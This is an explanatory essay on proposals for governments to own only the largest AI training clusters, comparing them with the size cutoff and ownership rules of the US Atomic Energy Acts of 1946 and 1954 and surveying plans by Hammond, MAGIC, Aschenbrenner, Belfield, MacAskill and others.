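# State Ownership of Only the Largest AI Training Clusters

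## What a frontier training cluster is and what the state might own

A computing cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work together on one computation. Companies train their most capable AI models on the biggest clusters. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that a government take control of these clusters and leave the rest of the industry alone. In the simplest version, the state owns every training facility above a certain size, and everyone else may buy AI chips, rent them out and run smaller clusters as before. The US Congress made a similar distinction in 1946, when it decided that only the federal government could own large plants for making nuclear material but exempted small ones.

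*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is an early statement of the idea for AI. It sorts AI work into three tiers by risk. Companies could keep building products on existing models without interference. To train a model slightly stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially and accept outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only in secured, government-owned data centers, where the companies' own researchers would work under official oversight. The plan allows for lowering the size limit if someone discovers a more efficient way to train.

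### Inside the facility

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and later found well suited to the arithmetic of AI. A server holds four or eight of Nvidia's H100s, the GPUs that analysts use as a standard for comparison. Switches and cables connect the servers, and the surrounding equipment supplies electricity and removes heat.

One example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centers using satellite images and permits. Its profile of the site, *Colossus 2*, lists 121 chillers and a battery facility beside the first building by September 2025, with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. By mid-2026 the site had cost an estimated $35.8 billion, when it had about three quarters of its present capacity. A government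 that owned only the chips would still depend on whoever owned the turbines and chillers, so to be useful, state ownership has to cover most of the campus.

Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center by computing capacity in November 2026, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip) and 1,246 megawatts. It puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.019 million H100-equivalents. A data center may not be a single cluster, because Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center whether or not a network joins them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* adds that one site may run many jobs at once for different users. The figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a single training run could use at each site.

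### Why the chips stand close together

A large model does not fit on one chip. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and training needs more memory for its working data. Meta spread the model across 16,384 H100s.

Training then proceeds in steps. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of text. From the errors, the group calculates how every parameter ought to change. All the groups then pool these corrections, apply the same update, and begin the next step with identical copies. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, set out what this routine demands of the hardware: delays of a few millionths of a second between chips, and links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. No step ends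 until every chip has finished its part, so one slow or broken device can stall the whole run. (Their own system is an attempt to do without such a cluster, and has trained a fairly small model over the internet.)

At the scale of the largest clusters, this coupling can waste much of the training time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with about 100,000 chips. Something fails every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful training. The paper's method lets the healthy copies of the model keep training while a broken one restarts, which raises the useful share to 80%.

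The same engineers consider it unavoidable that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs will occupy several buildings. Compared with the delay between two chips in the same rack, the delay is 7 times longer between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings. They therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building and send only the pooled corrections between buildings. A state that wants to own such a cluster would be taking on a campus with a private network.

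That description fits pre-training best. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Later, in reinforcement-learning post-training, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model toward the better ones. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. The same data center can host all three, and an observer cannot tell from its size which of them it is running.

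### Capacity and total work

The debate uses two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A cluster's capacity is the number of operations it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

Converting one into the other takes a chip's speed and a guess at how much of that speed the run achieves. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but this figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips zeros in the data and which large training runs rarely use. Without it the rate is half, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's specification page, states: about 989 trillion. Nor do chips in a real run stay fully busy, since they spend time waiting for data and for one another. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*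 (2026) puts the utilization of frontier training at 40% to 70% of peak. With 100,000 H100s and the lower end of that range:

100,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

At 70% utilization the same run would take about 17 days. A single H100 at 40% would need some 8,000 years.

A cluster's measured FLOP/s also depends on numerical precision. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations doubles the figure for the same building. A law that sets a limit in FLOP/s therefore has to specify the precision.

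A limit on cluster capacity slows large training runs but does not prevent them. Ten thousand H100s could do the same 10^26 FLOP in about 293 days, and the whole of Colossus 2 could do it in about two if its owner devoted it to one run. The limit may be enough to control the frontier, because a developer who needs ten months for a run that a rival finishes in two days will rarely be ahead, but it would not keep a particular capability out of private hands altogether. A training-compute threshold, which limits the total FLOP used to train one model, would also cover slow runs on small clusters, but someone would have to track what the machines are doing over months.

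### Why size draws the line

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the reasoning. It begins with the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms, and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. The paper draws several consequences from the fact that chips, by contrast, are physical objects.

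Compute is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place need a large building, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. The supply chain is also narrow, since one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Finally, compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The United States has already based reporting rules on such quantities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

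None of this would help if small machines could produce the best models. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350 million-fold over 13 years. The price of computing fell much more slowly, so most of the growth came from developers spending more and building bigger clusters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concluded that governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, because no university, start-up or open-source group could raise the money for a frontier training run.

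The case has since grown stronger on cost and visibility. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts, whereas Colossus 2 draws more than a thousand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene site will need $32 billion and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Such projects are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group's researchers, with no official powers, had covered sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

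Sastry and colleagues listed many of the weak points in this reasoning. An inspector who finds a building still doesn't know what runs inside it. An operator might put a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built that way. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a specialized model trained on little compute could still be dangerous. Belfield said explicitly that the reasoning would be much weaker if larger runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains, if algorithms improved significantly, or if training across many sites advanced.

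What counts as "large" also keeps growing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record computing capacity for a single data center had doubled every seven months since the summer of 2024. Colossus 1, the record holder in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, had roughly one fifteenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

The ownership proposals exclude small-scale computing, as Sastry and colleagues recommended for any controls. But their argument supports only that exclusion, not public ownership of large clusters. A large cluster is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, which makes it as convenient to cover with a reporting rule as to take into state ownership. Sastry and the many coauthors also disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable.

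### Ownership, licensing and custody

Suppose a company called Northfield wants to spend two months training a new model on a campus of 500,000 H100-equivalents in Ohio. The state could control that campus in three ways, which differ in who owns it, who operates the machines and who can stop the training run.

Under ownership, the state holds legal title to the campus. It might operate the machines with its own staff or hire a private firm to do so, which is called contractor operation. The contractor could even be Northfield. The company trains its model as a customer, and the government, like any owner, can end the run under the terms of the contract or, as a last resort, by cutting the power. AI developers already rent clusters. Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses, and Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The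 contract would also have to settle who owns the finished model, because the model is a file that someone can copy and carry away, and title to the campus doesn't determine who owns it.

Under licensing, Northfield still owns and operates the campus but needs official permission to build or run it. Belfield sketched how such a regime might grow. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. Runs that broke the rules would have to halt. The regulator can order Northfield to stop a run, but only if it knows the run is happening, and Northfield's own employees would have to carry out the order. If they ignore it, the regulator must turn to penalties or cut off the company's supply of new chips. Sastry and colleagues recorded critics' concerns that licences would shield established companies from competition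 and let them capture the regulator.

Custody resembles a bonded warehouse, where a merchant still owns the goods but customs officers control the door. Northfield may keep title to its chips, and its engineers may operate them, but the authorities guard or monitor the facility that houses the chips. Officials who only monitor can raise an alarm, but must then rely on the same orders and penalties as a licensing body. Guards who control the building can act at once because, as Sastry and colleagues noted when explaining excludability, whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply.

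Whoever physically possesses a cluster has much of the power that people tend to attribute to its owner. If a government owned the Ohio campus but hired a contractor to operate it, the contractor's engineers might be the only people who understood what was running there. A government that owned nothing could still stop Northfield's run within minutes if it had guards posted at the switchgear.

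## The 1946 atomic energy law: owning large plants and exempting small ones

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits the atoms of fissionable material, chiefly plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235. During the Second World War, the US government built plants to make this material as part of the Manhattan Project, its bomb program. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and made it the "exclusive owner" of all facilities for producing fissionable material, except some small ones used in research.

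### The size cutoff in section 4

A production plant was exempt from Commission ownership only if it met two conditions. It had to be useful for research and development in fields such as nuclear processes, medicine or industrial uses of atomic energy. It also had to be too slow, "in the opinion of the Commission", for its operator to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time". Anyone who willfully owned a plant that was not exempt faced up to five years in prison, or a heavier penalty if they intended to injure the United States.

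This is a size cutoff without a number in it. Congress measured a plant by what it could accomplish, and the test amounts to a simple division:

largest exempt production rate = material needed for one weapon ÷ a "reasonable" time

Congress left the Commission to decide how much material was enough for a bomb and how long was a reasonable time to produce it. If the Commission had chosen six kilograms of plutonium and two years, the cutoff would have been three kilograms a year. If it had chosen one year instead, the cutoff would have been six, and plants able to produce between three and six kilograms a year would have moved from public to private ownership even though the plants themselves had not changed.

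The test also used a plant's *potential* production rate, so an owner could not escape it by promising to run the machinery slowly, and officials did not have to work out what the owner intended.

Leaving the cutoff to official opinion suited a field that was changing fast. If engineers found a quicker way to make plutonium, the Commission could revise its view of a plant without waiting for a new law. But owners could not look up the limit, and they might lose an exemption because officials had changed their minds. Courts could review the Commission's actions, but an outsider would probably have struggled to contest a technical judgment when much of the evidence was secret.

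Congress also directed the Commission to monitor the exempt plants by frequently inspecting any production of fissionable material in research facilities and requiring regular reports on it.

### Contractors, licenses and compensation

The Commission owned the big plants but mostly hired contractors to run them, as Section 4 allowed. The contractors had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspection, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. At least once a year, the President decided how much material the plants would make.

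*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, explains that the Commission took over this system from the Manhattan Project because it had no workable alternative. Hiring the contractors' scientists and engineers directly would have risked long delays, and no commissioner felt strongly that the government should operate the plants itself. Union Carbide therefore ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

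The arrangement let the Commission begin with a small administrative staff, but it also gave a few companies experience that nobody else could get. By 1954 the Commission and President Eisenhower worried that these companies would dominate any private nuclear industry, and Congress required holders of certain patents to license them to others for five years.

Section 4 also covered equipment suppliers. Except for research, nobody could make, transfer or acquire a production facility without a license, and the law defined "facility" to include any important part specially designed for one. The Commission could therefore stop a plant when its builders tried to order components, long before there was a building to inspect.

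The Commission could take private property when necessary, but it had to pay just compensation, and it set the amount itself. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for any further compensation due. The government never had to compensate a whole industry, because it already owned the large plants. The President only had to transfer them from one agency to another.

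An AI version of the law would start from the opposite position, because private companies own nearly all the large clusters. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone was $35.8 billion by mid-2026. If officials offered that sum and SpaceXAI refused it, the government would have to pay almost $18 billion immediately under the 1946 procedure, and the company could sue for the rest.

### Ownership of every gram

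Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material in the country, with no size cutoff, including whatever the exempt research plants produced. The Commission compensated the producer and could let a laboratory keep the material on its premises, but the laboratory could not own it.

The Commission could then distribute material for research, medical therapy or licensed uses. Congress directed it to supply enough for "widespread independent research". But no applicant could receive enough to build a bomb, and the Commission had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety rules or used the material for something other than the stated purpose.

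The exemption for small plants would have been risky without section 5. Ten laboratories that could each make a tenth of a bomb's worth of plutonium would all have passed the section 4 test and could have pooled their output. Section 5 put the material under public ownership, which made pooling it illegal however small each contribution was.

The first university reactor shows how this worked in practice. NC State University's *History of the Nuclear Reactor Program* records that the Commission contracted for the 10-kilowatt reactor in June 1950, under the 1946 Act, and that the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in September 1953. It had generated 60,000 kilowatt-hours when corrosion shut it down in June 1955. Mazuzan and Walker put the energy in a pound of uranium 235 at about ten million kilowatt-hours, so the reactor split less than three grams of uranium in total. It could have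 made a few grams of new fissionable material at most, while a bomb takes kilograms.

The reactor's fuel was a bigger worry than its output. The fuel was bomb-grade, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The First Temple of the Atom*, and the reactor stood on a crowded campus where the only guard was a physics student with a guest book. The Atomic Energy Commission promised the fuel by contract but delivered it only after the college had resolved the outstanding safety questions and passed a final inspection, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. The Atomic Energy Commission did not need to own the college's building because it controlled the fuel, and the reactor could not run without it.

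### Private plants after 1954

Public ownership of the large plants became awkward once companies wanted to generate electricity. A reactor that contains uranium 238 turns some of it into plutonium as it runs, and section 7 of the 1946 Act barred the Commission from licensing any private use of atomic energy that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A law written with bombs in mind therefore also kept private companies from owning ordinary power reactors.

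The Commission got around this in 1953 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, by dividing ownership of the power station. It kept title to the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and electrical equipment. Duquesne would operate the whole plant and pay the government for steam. This allowed one project to go ahead, but Mazuzan and Walker take it as a sign that private projects would need a new law. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, had already called for repeal of the 1946 law in a 1950 magazine article that compared the American atomic monopoly unfavorably with Soviet ones.

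Congress rewrote the law in August 1954. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the Commission as exclusive owner of production facilities and kept the exemption for small research plants, but added an exemption for any facility the Commission licensed. A private company could now own a plant of any size if it obtained a license, which lasted up to 40 years. Foreign-controlled firms could not get one. The Justice Department (1957) described the result as some competition within an industry that the government still regulated closely.

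The size test moved to the definition of a "production facility," which now covered equipment that the Commission had determined, by rule, could make enough material to matter for national defense or could affect public health and safety. Small reactors also came under the licensing system. By 1955, 14 schools had applied for licenses to build them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Penn State University Breazeale Reactor*.

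The government kept ownership of the material itself for another decade. The Commission thought it impractical to let companies own reactors but not the fuel inside them. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy disagreed because it believed Congress would never accept private ownership of enough material for a weapon.

In 1954 Congress loosened the rule on distributing nuclear material. The 1946 law had kept anyone from obtaining enough for a bomb, but the new law replaced that limit on quantity with a requirement that the Commission set terms under which no user could build one. This suited an industry that might need a lot of fuel. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licenses, take back material and order the operation of private plants, with compensation for any damage. A 1964 law allowed private ownership of the material but left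 federal powers to regulate it intact, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile.

The United States required public ownership of its large atomic plants for eight years, then moved to licensing, mainly because the technology had acquired commercial uses that were still only predictions in 1946. Large AI clusters already earn money for their owners, so a government that took them over would immediately face the commercial pressure that took years to build against the Atomic Energy Commission.

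### The same law for training clusters

Most parts of the 1946 Act have a plausible counterpart in AI:

| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Counterpart for AI training |
|---|---|
| The Commission owns plants that make fissionable material | The state owns frontier-scale training clusters |
| Research plants too slow to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time stay private | Clusters too slow to train a dangerous model in a reasonable time stay private |
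| Contractors run the Commission's plants under inspection | AI or cloud companies run the state's clusters under inspection |
| Makers and buyers of production equipment and its special parts need a license | Makers and buyers of large clusters, and perhaps of AI chips, need a license |
| The government pays for plants it takes | The government pays for data centers it takes |
| The Commission owns all fissionable material and lets nobody have enough for a bomb | The state owns every AI chip and lets nobody have enough for a frontier run |

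The cutoff is easy to adapt to AI clusters. Instead of kilograms, officials would estimate the FLOP needed to train a model with some dangerous capability, then divide by a reasonable time. If the estimate were 10^26 FLOP, a figure used only for illustration, and the time were one year, the cutoff would be about 8,000 H100s, because a single H100 would need about 8,000 years for that run. If officials chose three months instead, the cutoff would rise to about 32,000. As with plutonium, the choice of period matters a great deal, and a law that didn't specify it would leave much of the decision to officials.

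The problem with the 10^26 figure is that the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as training methods improve. The material needed for a bomb stays within a fairly narrow range because of the physics of the chain reaction, although better designs can reduce it somewhat. If the computation needed fell to a tenth of the original figure, the one-year cutoff would drop from 8,000 chips to 800, and a company with 2,000 chips would be above the line without having bought any more.

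Wording like that of the 1946 law would handle this better than a fixed number, because officials could change their opinion. But if they applied the test faithfully, they would take over smaller and smaller data centers and eventually break the promise to own only the largest. Holding the cutoff steady would keep that promise, but private clusters would eventually reach the dangerous capability. The Atomic Energy Commission did not face this choice in a similar form.

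The state could instead own whichever clusters can train the most capable models of the day, without targeting any particular capability. The cutoff could then rise as clusters grew. This policy is coherent, but the 1946 Act is a poor precedent for it because Congress wanted to keep private parties from making *any* bomb, even a crude one that the government's own weapons had long surpassed.

The research condition makes the 1946 law stricter than the AI proposals. Under the law, a company could not have a small plant for purely commercial production, whereas the AI proposals would let it run a small cluster for any purpose.

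The last row of the table shows a larger difference. The AI proposals leave chips in private hands, so they have no equivalent of the rule that stopped ten small laboratories from combining their plutonium. Ten companies with 800 chips each could sell them to a single buyer or link them over a network, and officials would have to notice the combination after it had formed. In 1946 the Commission could own all the plutonium with little effect on private business, which had hardly any use for it. Public ownership of every AI chip would mean nationalizing much of the computing industry, which the proposals are designed to avoid.

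The counterpart of plutonium could also be the trained model rather than the chip, since the model is what a training cluster produces. A state could claim title to every model above some level of capability. But it could not recall a model the way the Commission could recall plutonium, because a company that returned a model might still have a copy.

Secrecy also helped keep the 1946 cutoff effective. Congress made it a crime to share data about producing fissionable material with reason to believe it would harm the United States, and an offender who intended that harm could be sentenced to death. The owner of a small plant therefore could not count on learning about a better process from a journal. AI developers can often learn about better methods from published work, and each published improvement increases what a cluster below the cutoff can do.

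## Proposals for government-owned frontier training clusters

A government can run its own large AI cluster alongside private ones without taking anything away from companies. This is a public option, like a city swimming pool in an area that also has private pools. The 1946 Act instead created a state monopoly above a size cutoff by making it a crime for anyone else to own a large plant.

Since 2023 many writers have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI" or a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Neither label shows whether companies could still carry out the largest training runs on their own premises once the government's cluster had opened. Few of the proposals clearly rule this out.

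### Hammond's secured data centers

In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond sorts AI work into three tiers and proposes confining the top one, "Red", to government-owned data centers. His plan remains the clearest example of limiting state ownership to the largest training clusters. He would require the leaders of the main AI companies to join a public-private venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency.

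The data centers would be air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond wanted sites around the country, with only some reserved for Red projects. The others would serve as a public option alongside the monopoly, where outside researchers would study how large models work internally and government agencies would train models on sensitive data.

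Hammond wanted the government to pay for models more powerful than any company could profitably train, including some that might be dangerous, to learn how they behaved years before they reached the market. He did not want to slow AI down. He thought several billion dollars would be enough and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion in 2023 money. Colossus 2 alone had cost more than that by mid-2026. Since companies could do Red work nowhere else, Congress's spending on the public clusters would largely determine how fast the American frontier moved.

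The post gives no number for the cutoff. Hammond expected the tiers to be negotiated with expert advice, and suggested the size of a training run as a convenient proxy for its risk. The company leaders in the venture would start by writing safety protocols and deciding what fell outside its scope. The biggest AI companies would therefore help set a cutoff that also applied to their smaller competitors.

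Hammond's rule also applies to training runs, not data centers. A company could own a million chips and use them to answer customers' questions without breaking the rule, as long as it didn't use them for a Red run. Officials would therefore still need to know how companies were using their clusters after the government had built its own. Hammond proposed requiring every AI company under US jurisdiction to disclose its medium-risk and high-risk work, but a company planning a secret Red run would be unlikely to report it.

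### One facility for the whole world

The investor Ian Hogarth published a similar idea a month before Hammond. In his Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he imagined an "island", a highly secure, air-gapped facility where experts would work on AI far beyond human ability. All other attempts to build such systems would be illegal, and companies could sell the results "off-island" only once the systems were provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as an example of governments jointly running research without a profit motive. The ban depends on what researchers are trying to build, so it would apply to anyone pursuing such systems, whatever the size of their cluster.

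In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to train models using more than a certain amount of computation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. The consortium would hire its own researchers, and member states would share the benefits. Its facility would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, though the plan allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories if a single site proved too stifling.

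Hausenloy and colleagues argued for a monopoly on the grounds that a model can gain abilities quickly during training, and an auditor who tests it afterward may be too late. They wanted overseers who could watch a run continuously and abort it. This is a good argument for giving someone the power to stop a run, but overseers at a privately owned cluster could have that power too.

They suggested a training-compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies would have to refuse any larger job, and member states would later track chips and restrict their export to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Belfield estimated that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the consortium's monopoly would have started at a twentieth of the training compute of the best model then on sale. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could do a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,500 times that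 capacity.

MAGIC therefore has the same structure as the limited design but a far lower cutoff, which Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to lower further as training methods improved. They said that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected. That was probably true of most narrow systems in 2023, because they were small. But a limit in FLOP applies to large medical models as well as large general ones, so narrow systems would be unaffected only while they stayed under the limit.

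The paper leaves out the politics of the ban and the laws needed to enforce it. *Taking control* (2023) adds a worldwide cap on training compute, which is meant to let the consortium do its research without racing anyone. It also makes the consortium responsible for preventing illegal AI development elsewhere. The consortium would then police its own competitors, so it would have an obvious interest in how strictly the ban was enforced.

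### American projects with private partners

Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI* reprints a 2023 Politico essay in which Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called on the US government to nationalize the "nuclear reactors" of AI, by which he meant the most advanced models rather than the clusters that train them. A new Humane AI Commission, run by AI experts, would control these models. Jennings compared this to the wartime takeover of parts of American manufacturing, but did not say how advanced a model had to be before the commission could take it over.

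Jennings came to distrust ordinary regulation after an incident in 2014 at a laboratory Jennings ran, which was training an image-recognition program called NeuralEye to match different photographs of the same person. When a colleague entered a picture of his son, who was not in the training data, the program ranked the father third among 14,000 faces. Nobody had trained it to recognize relatives, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm could not explain the result. Jennings concluded that disclosure rules would achieve little and that Congress could not write safeguards fast enough.

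A federal commission would gain the power to decide how people use the models, but it would not understand them any better. It could easily lose that power if the companies kept their clusters, because a company that had handed over its best model could train another.

In *IV. The Project*, part of the widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, in which the developers agreed more or less voluntarily to merge. This would not have to involve literal nationalization. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the venture would build a trillion-dollar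 cluster.

Aschenbrenner described this mainly as a forecast but also defended it, arguing that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner also argued that a chief executive should not command what was expected to become the most powerful military technology in the world. Regulation might work if AI advanced slowly, but Aschenbrenner doubted that it could cope with a year in which the situation changed every week.

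Situational Awareness limits government control more by time than by cluster size. The government would direct the most advanced work until the emergency had passed, and companies would then be free to develop civilian uses, much as Boeing built military bombers before using the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner left open who would own the trillion-dollar cluster, but he expected the government to provide physical security for the data centers, which amounts to custody whoever owns them.

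The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as its first recommendation. All 12 members of this advisory body approved the report. The commission asked Congress for money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating, a defense priority that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation does not include a state-owned cluster, a size cutoff or a limit on private training. It would make the government a very large customer, rather than the owner of the plants as in the original Manhattan Project.

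For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center builders, about how the United States could develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They concluded that the project would need a new data center. Existing ones rely on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage equipment, and the Harrises thought it impossible to add adequate security to a finished building. On this view, Colossus 2 would be unsuitable for the project even if the government bought it.

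Their chapter on "project ownership" is about which agency should be in charge, probably the Department of Energy, and does not settle who would hold title to the building. Most of the energy and defense specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Officials would instead supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The department might also pay a group of federally funded research centers to oversee the work, somewhat like the arrangement at Los Alamos.

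Cost was another reason Harris and Harris favored private partners. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They proposed that private investors keep paying for the development of more capable AI and receive profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund. They wanted to concentrate investment in one project but did not propose a law against training elsewhere.

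### Allied projects

Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading chip, cloud and AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter program, in which one company leads, others act as subcontractors, and allied governments contribute money in return for access. Belfield admits that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would protect them, and the US government would make most decisions after consulting its partners.

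Belfield considered outright nationalization very unlikely. Buying the big technology companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke a political and legal fight. The partnership would instead start with one pilot cluster and one frontier model. If that went well, it would buy the next generation of chips and build a bigger cluster, deciding again every year or two. At this stage it would be a public option, because companies would remain free to compete with it.

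The change would come later and would not involve a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, for a set period. Once the partnership moved to the next generation, it could sell its old chips to licensed companies and public bodies. Private developers could join the partnership, train smaller models of their own, or build on models the partnership released. Belfield compares the partnership to a central plant that enriches uranium and supplies it to power stations.

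The line would then run between generations of chips. Officials could police this more easily than a line based on FLOP, because they would only have to watch a handful of sellers. But if the new chips were three times as fast as the old ones, a rich company could match the partnership's cluster by linking three times as many old chips. This would cost more in electricity and networking, but it would be legal. Belfield's plan would make private frontier training expensive and slow, which may be enough to keep companies behind, but it would not create a legal monopoly.

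*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, includes a draft treaty whose founding members would agree to stop all frontier training outside a joint project. Those members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wanted it to be far enough ahead of everyone else to be able to pause.

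MacAskill modeled the ownership structure on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. The rest would be for sale, including to companies, but only countries could vote. The United States could decide most matters alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders.

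The plan also includes safeguards in case the host country ignores the vote. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each finished model and divide it among the founders, so that using it would require two thirds of them to agree. MacAskill evidently didn't expect legal ownership to restrain a government that had the machines on its own soil. However, the kill switches might also let any one of the nine governments halt a training run that the other eight wanted to finish.

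MacAskill called the plan unfinished and expected many of its details to be wrong. A companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, argues for a much smaller monopoly. The project would have sole rights only to training that both exceeds a FLOP threshold and aims at a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research or designing pathogens. A company could still do a very large training run to build a model for cancer screening or forecasting.

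This would spare a lot of useful work, but officials would have to judge a run by its purpose. MacAskill thought they could, because few companies can afford such runs, so inspectors could test each model at intervals during training and supervisors could work inside the company. The harder problem is that useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A model that excels at programming is likely to be good at programming AI systems too, so the ban might cover one of the industry's main products. Companies would also keep their largest clusters under supervision, which is closer to licensing than to state ownership.

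### The missing limit on cluster size

None of these writers sets the cutoff as the capacity of a cluster. They draw it around a training run, a goal, a model or a generation of chips:

| Proposal | Who would own the main clusters | Who would train the models | What companies could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | US government | AI companies under official oversight | The riskiest training runs on their own premises |
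| Hogarth | Probably an intergovernmental body | Experts at the secure facility | Try to build "God-like" AI |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | International consortium | The consortium's researchers | Any run above 10^24 FLOP |
| Jennings | Not specified | Not specified | Control the most advanced models |
| Aschenbrenner | Not specified | Merged AI companies | Compete at the frontier during the emergency |
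| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Private companies | Private companies | Nothing |
| Harris and Harris | Not specified | AI companies in a partnership | Nothing specified |
| Belfield | Allied public-private partnership | Partner companies | Buy the newest chips, in the final phase |
| MacAskill | International body with shareholders | Companies under contract | Frontier training |

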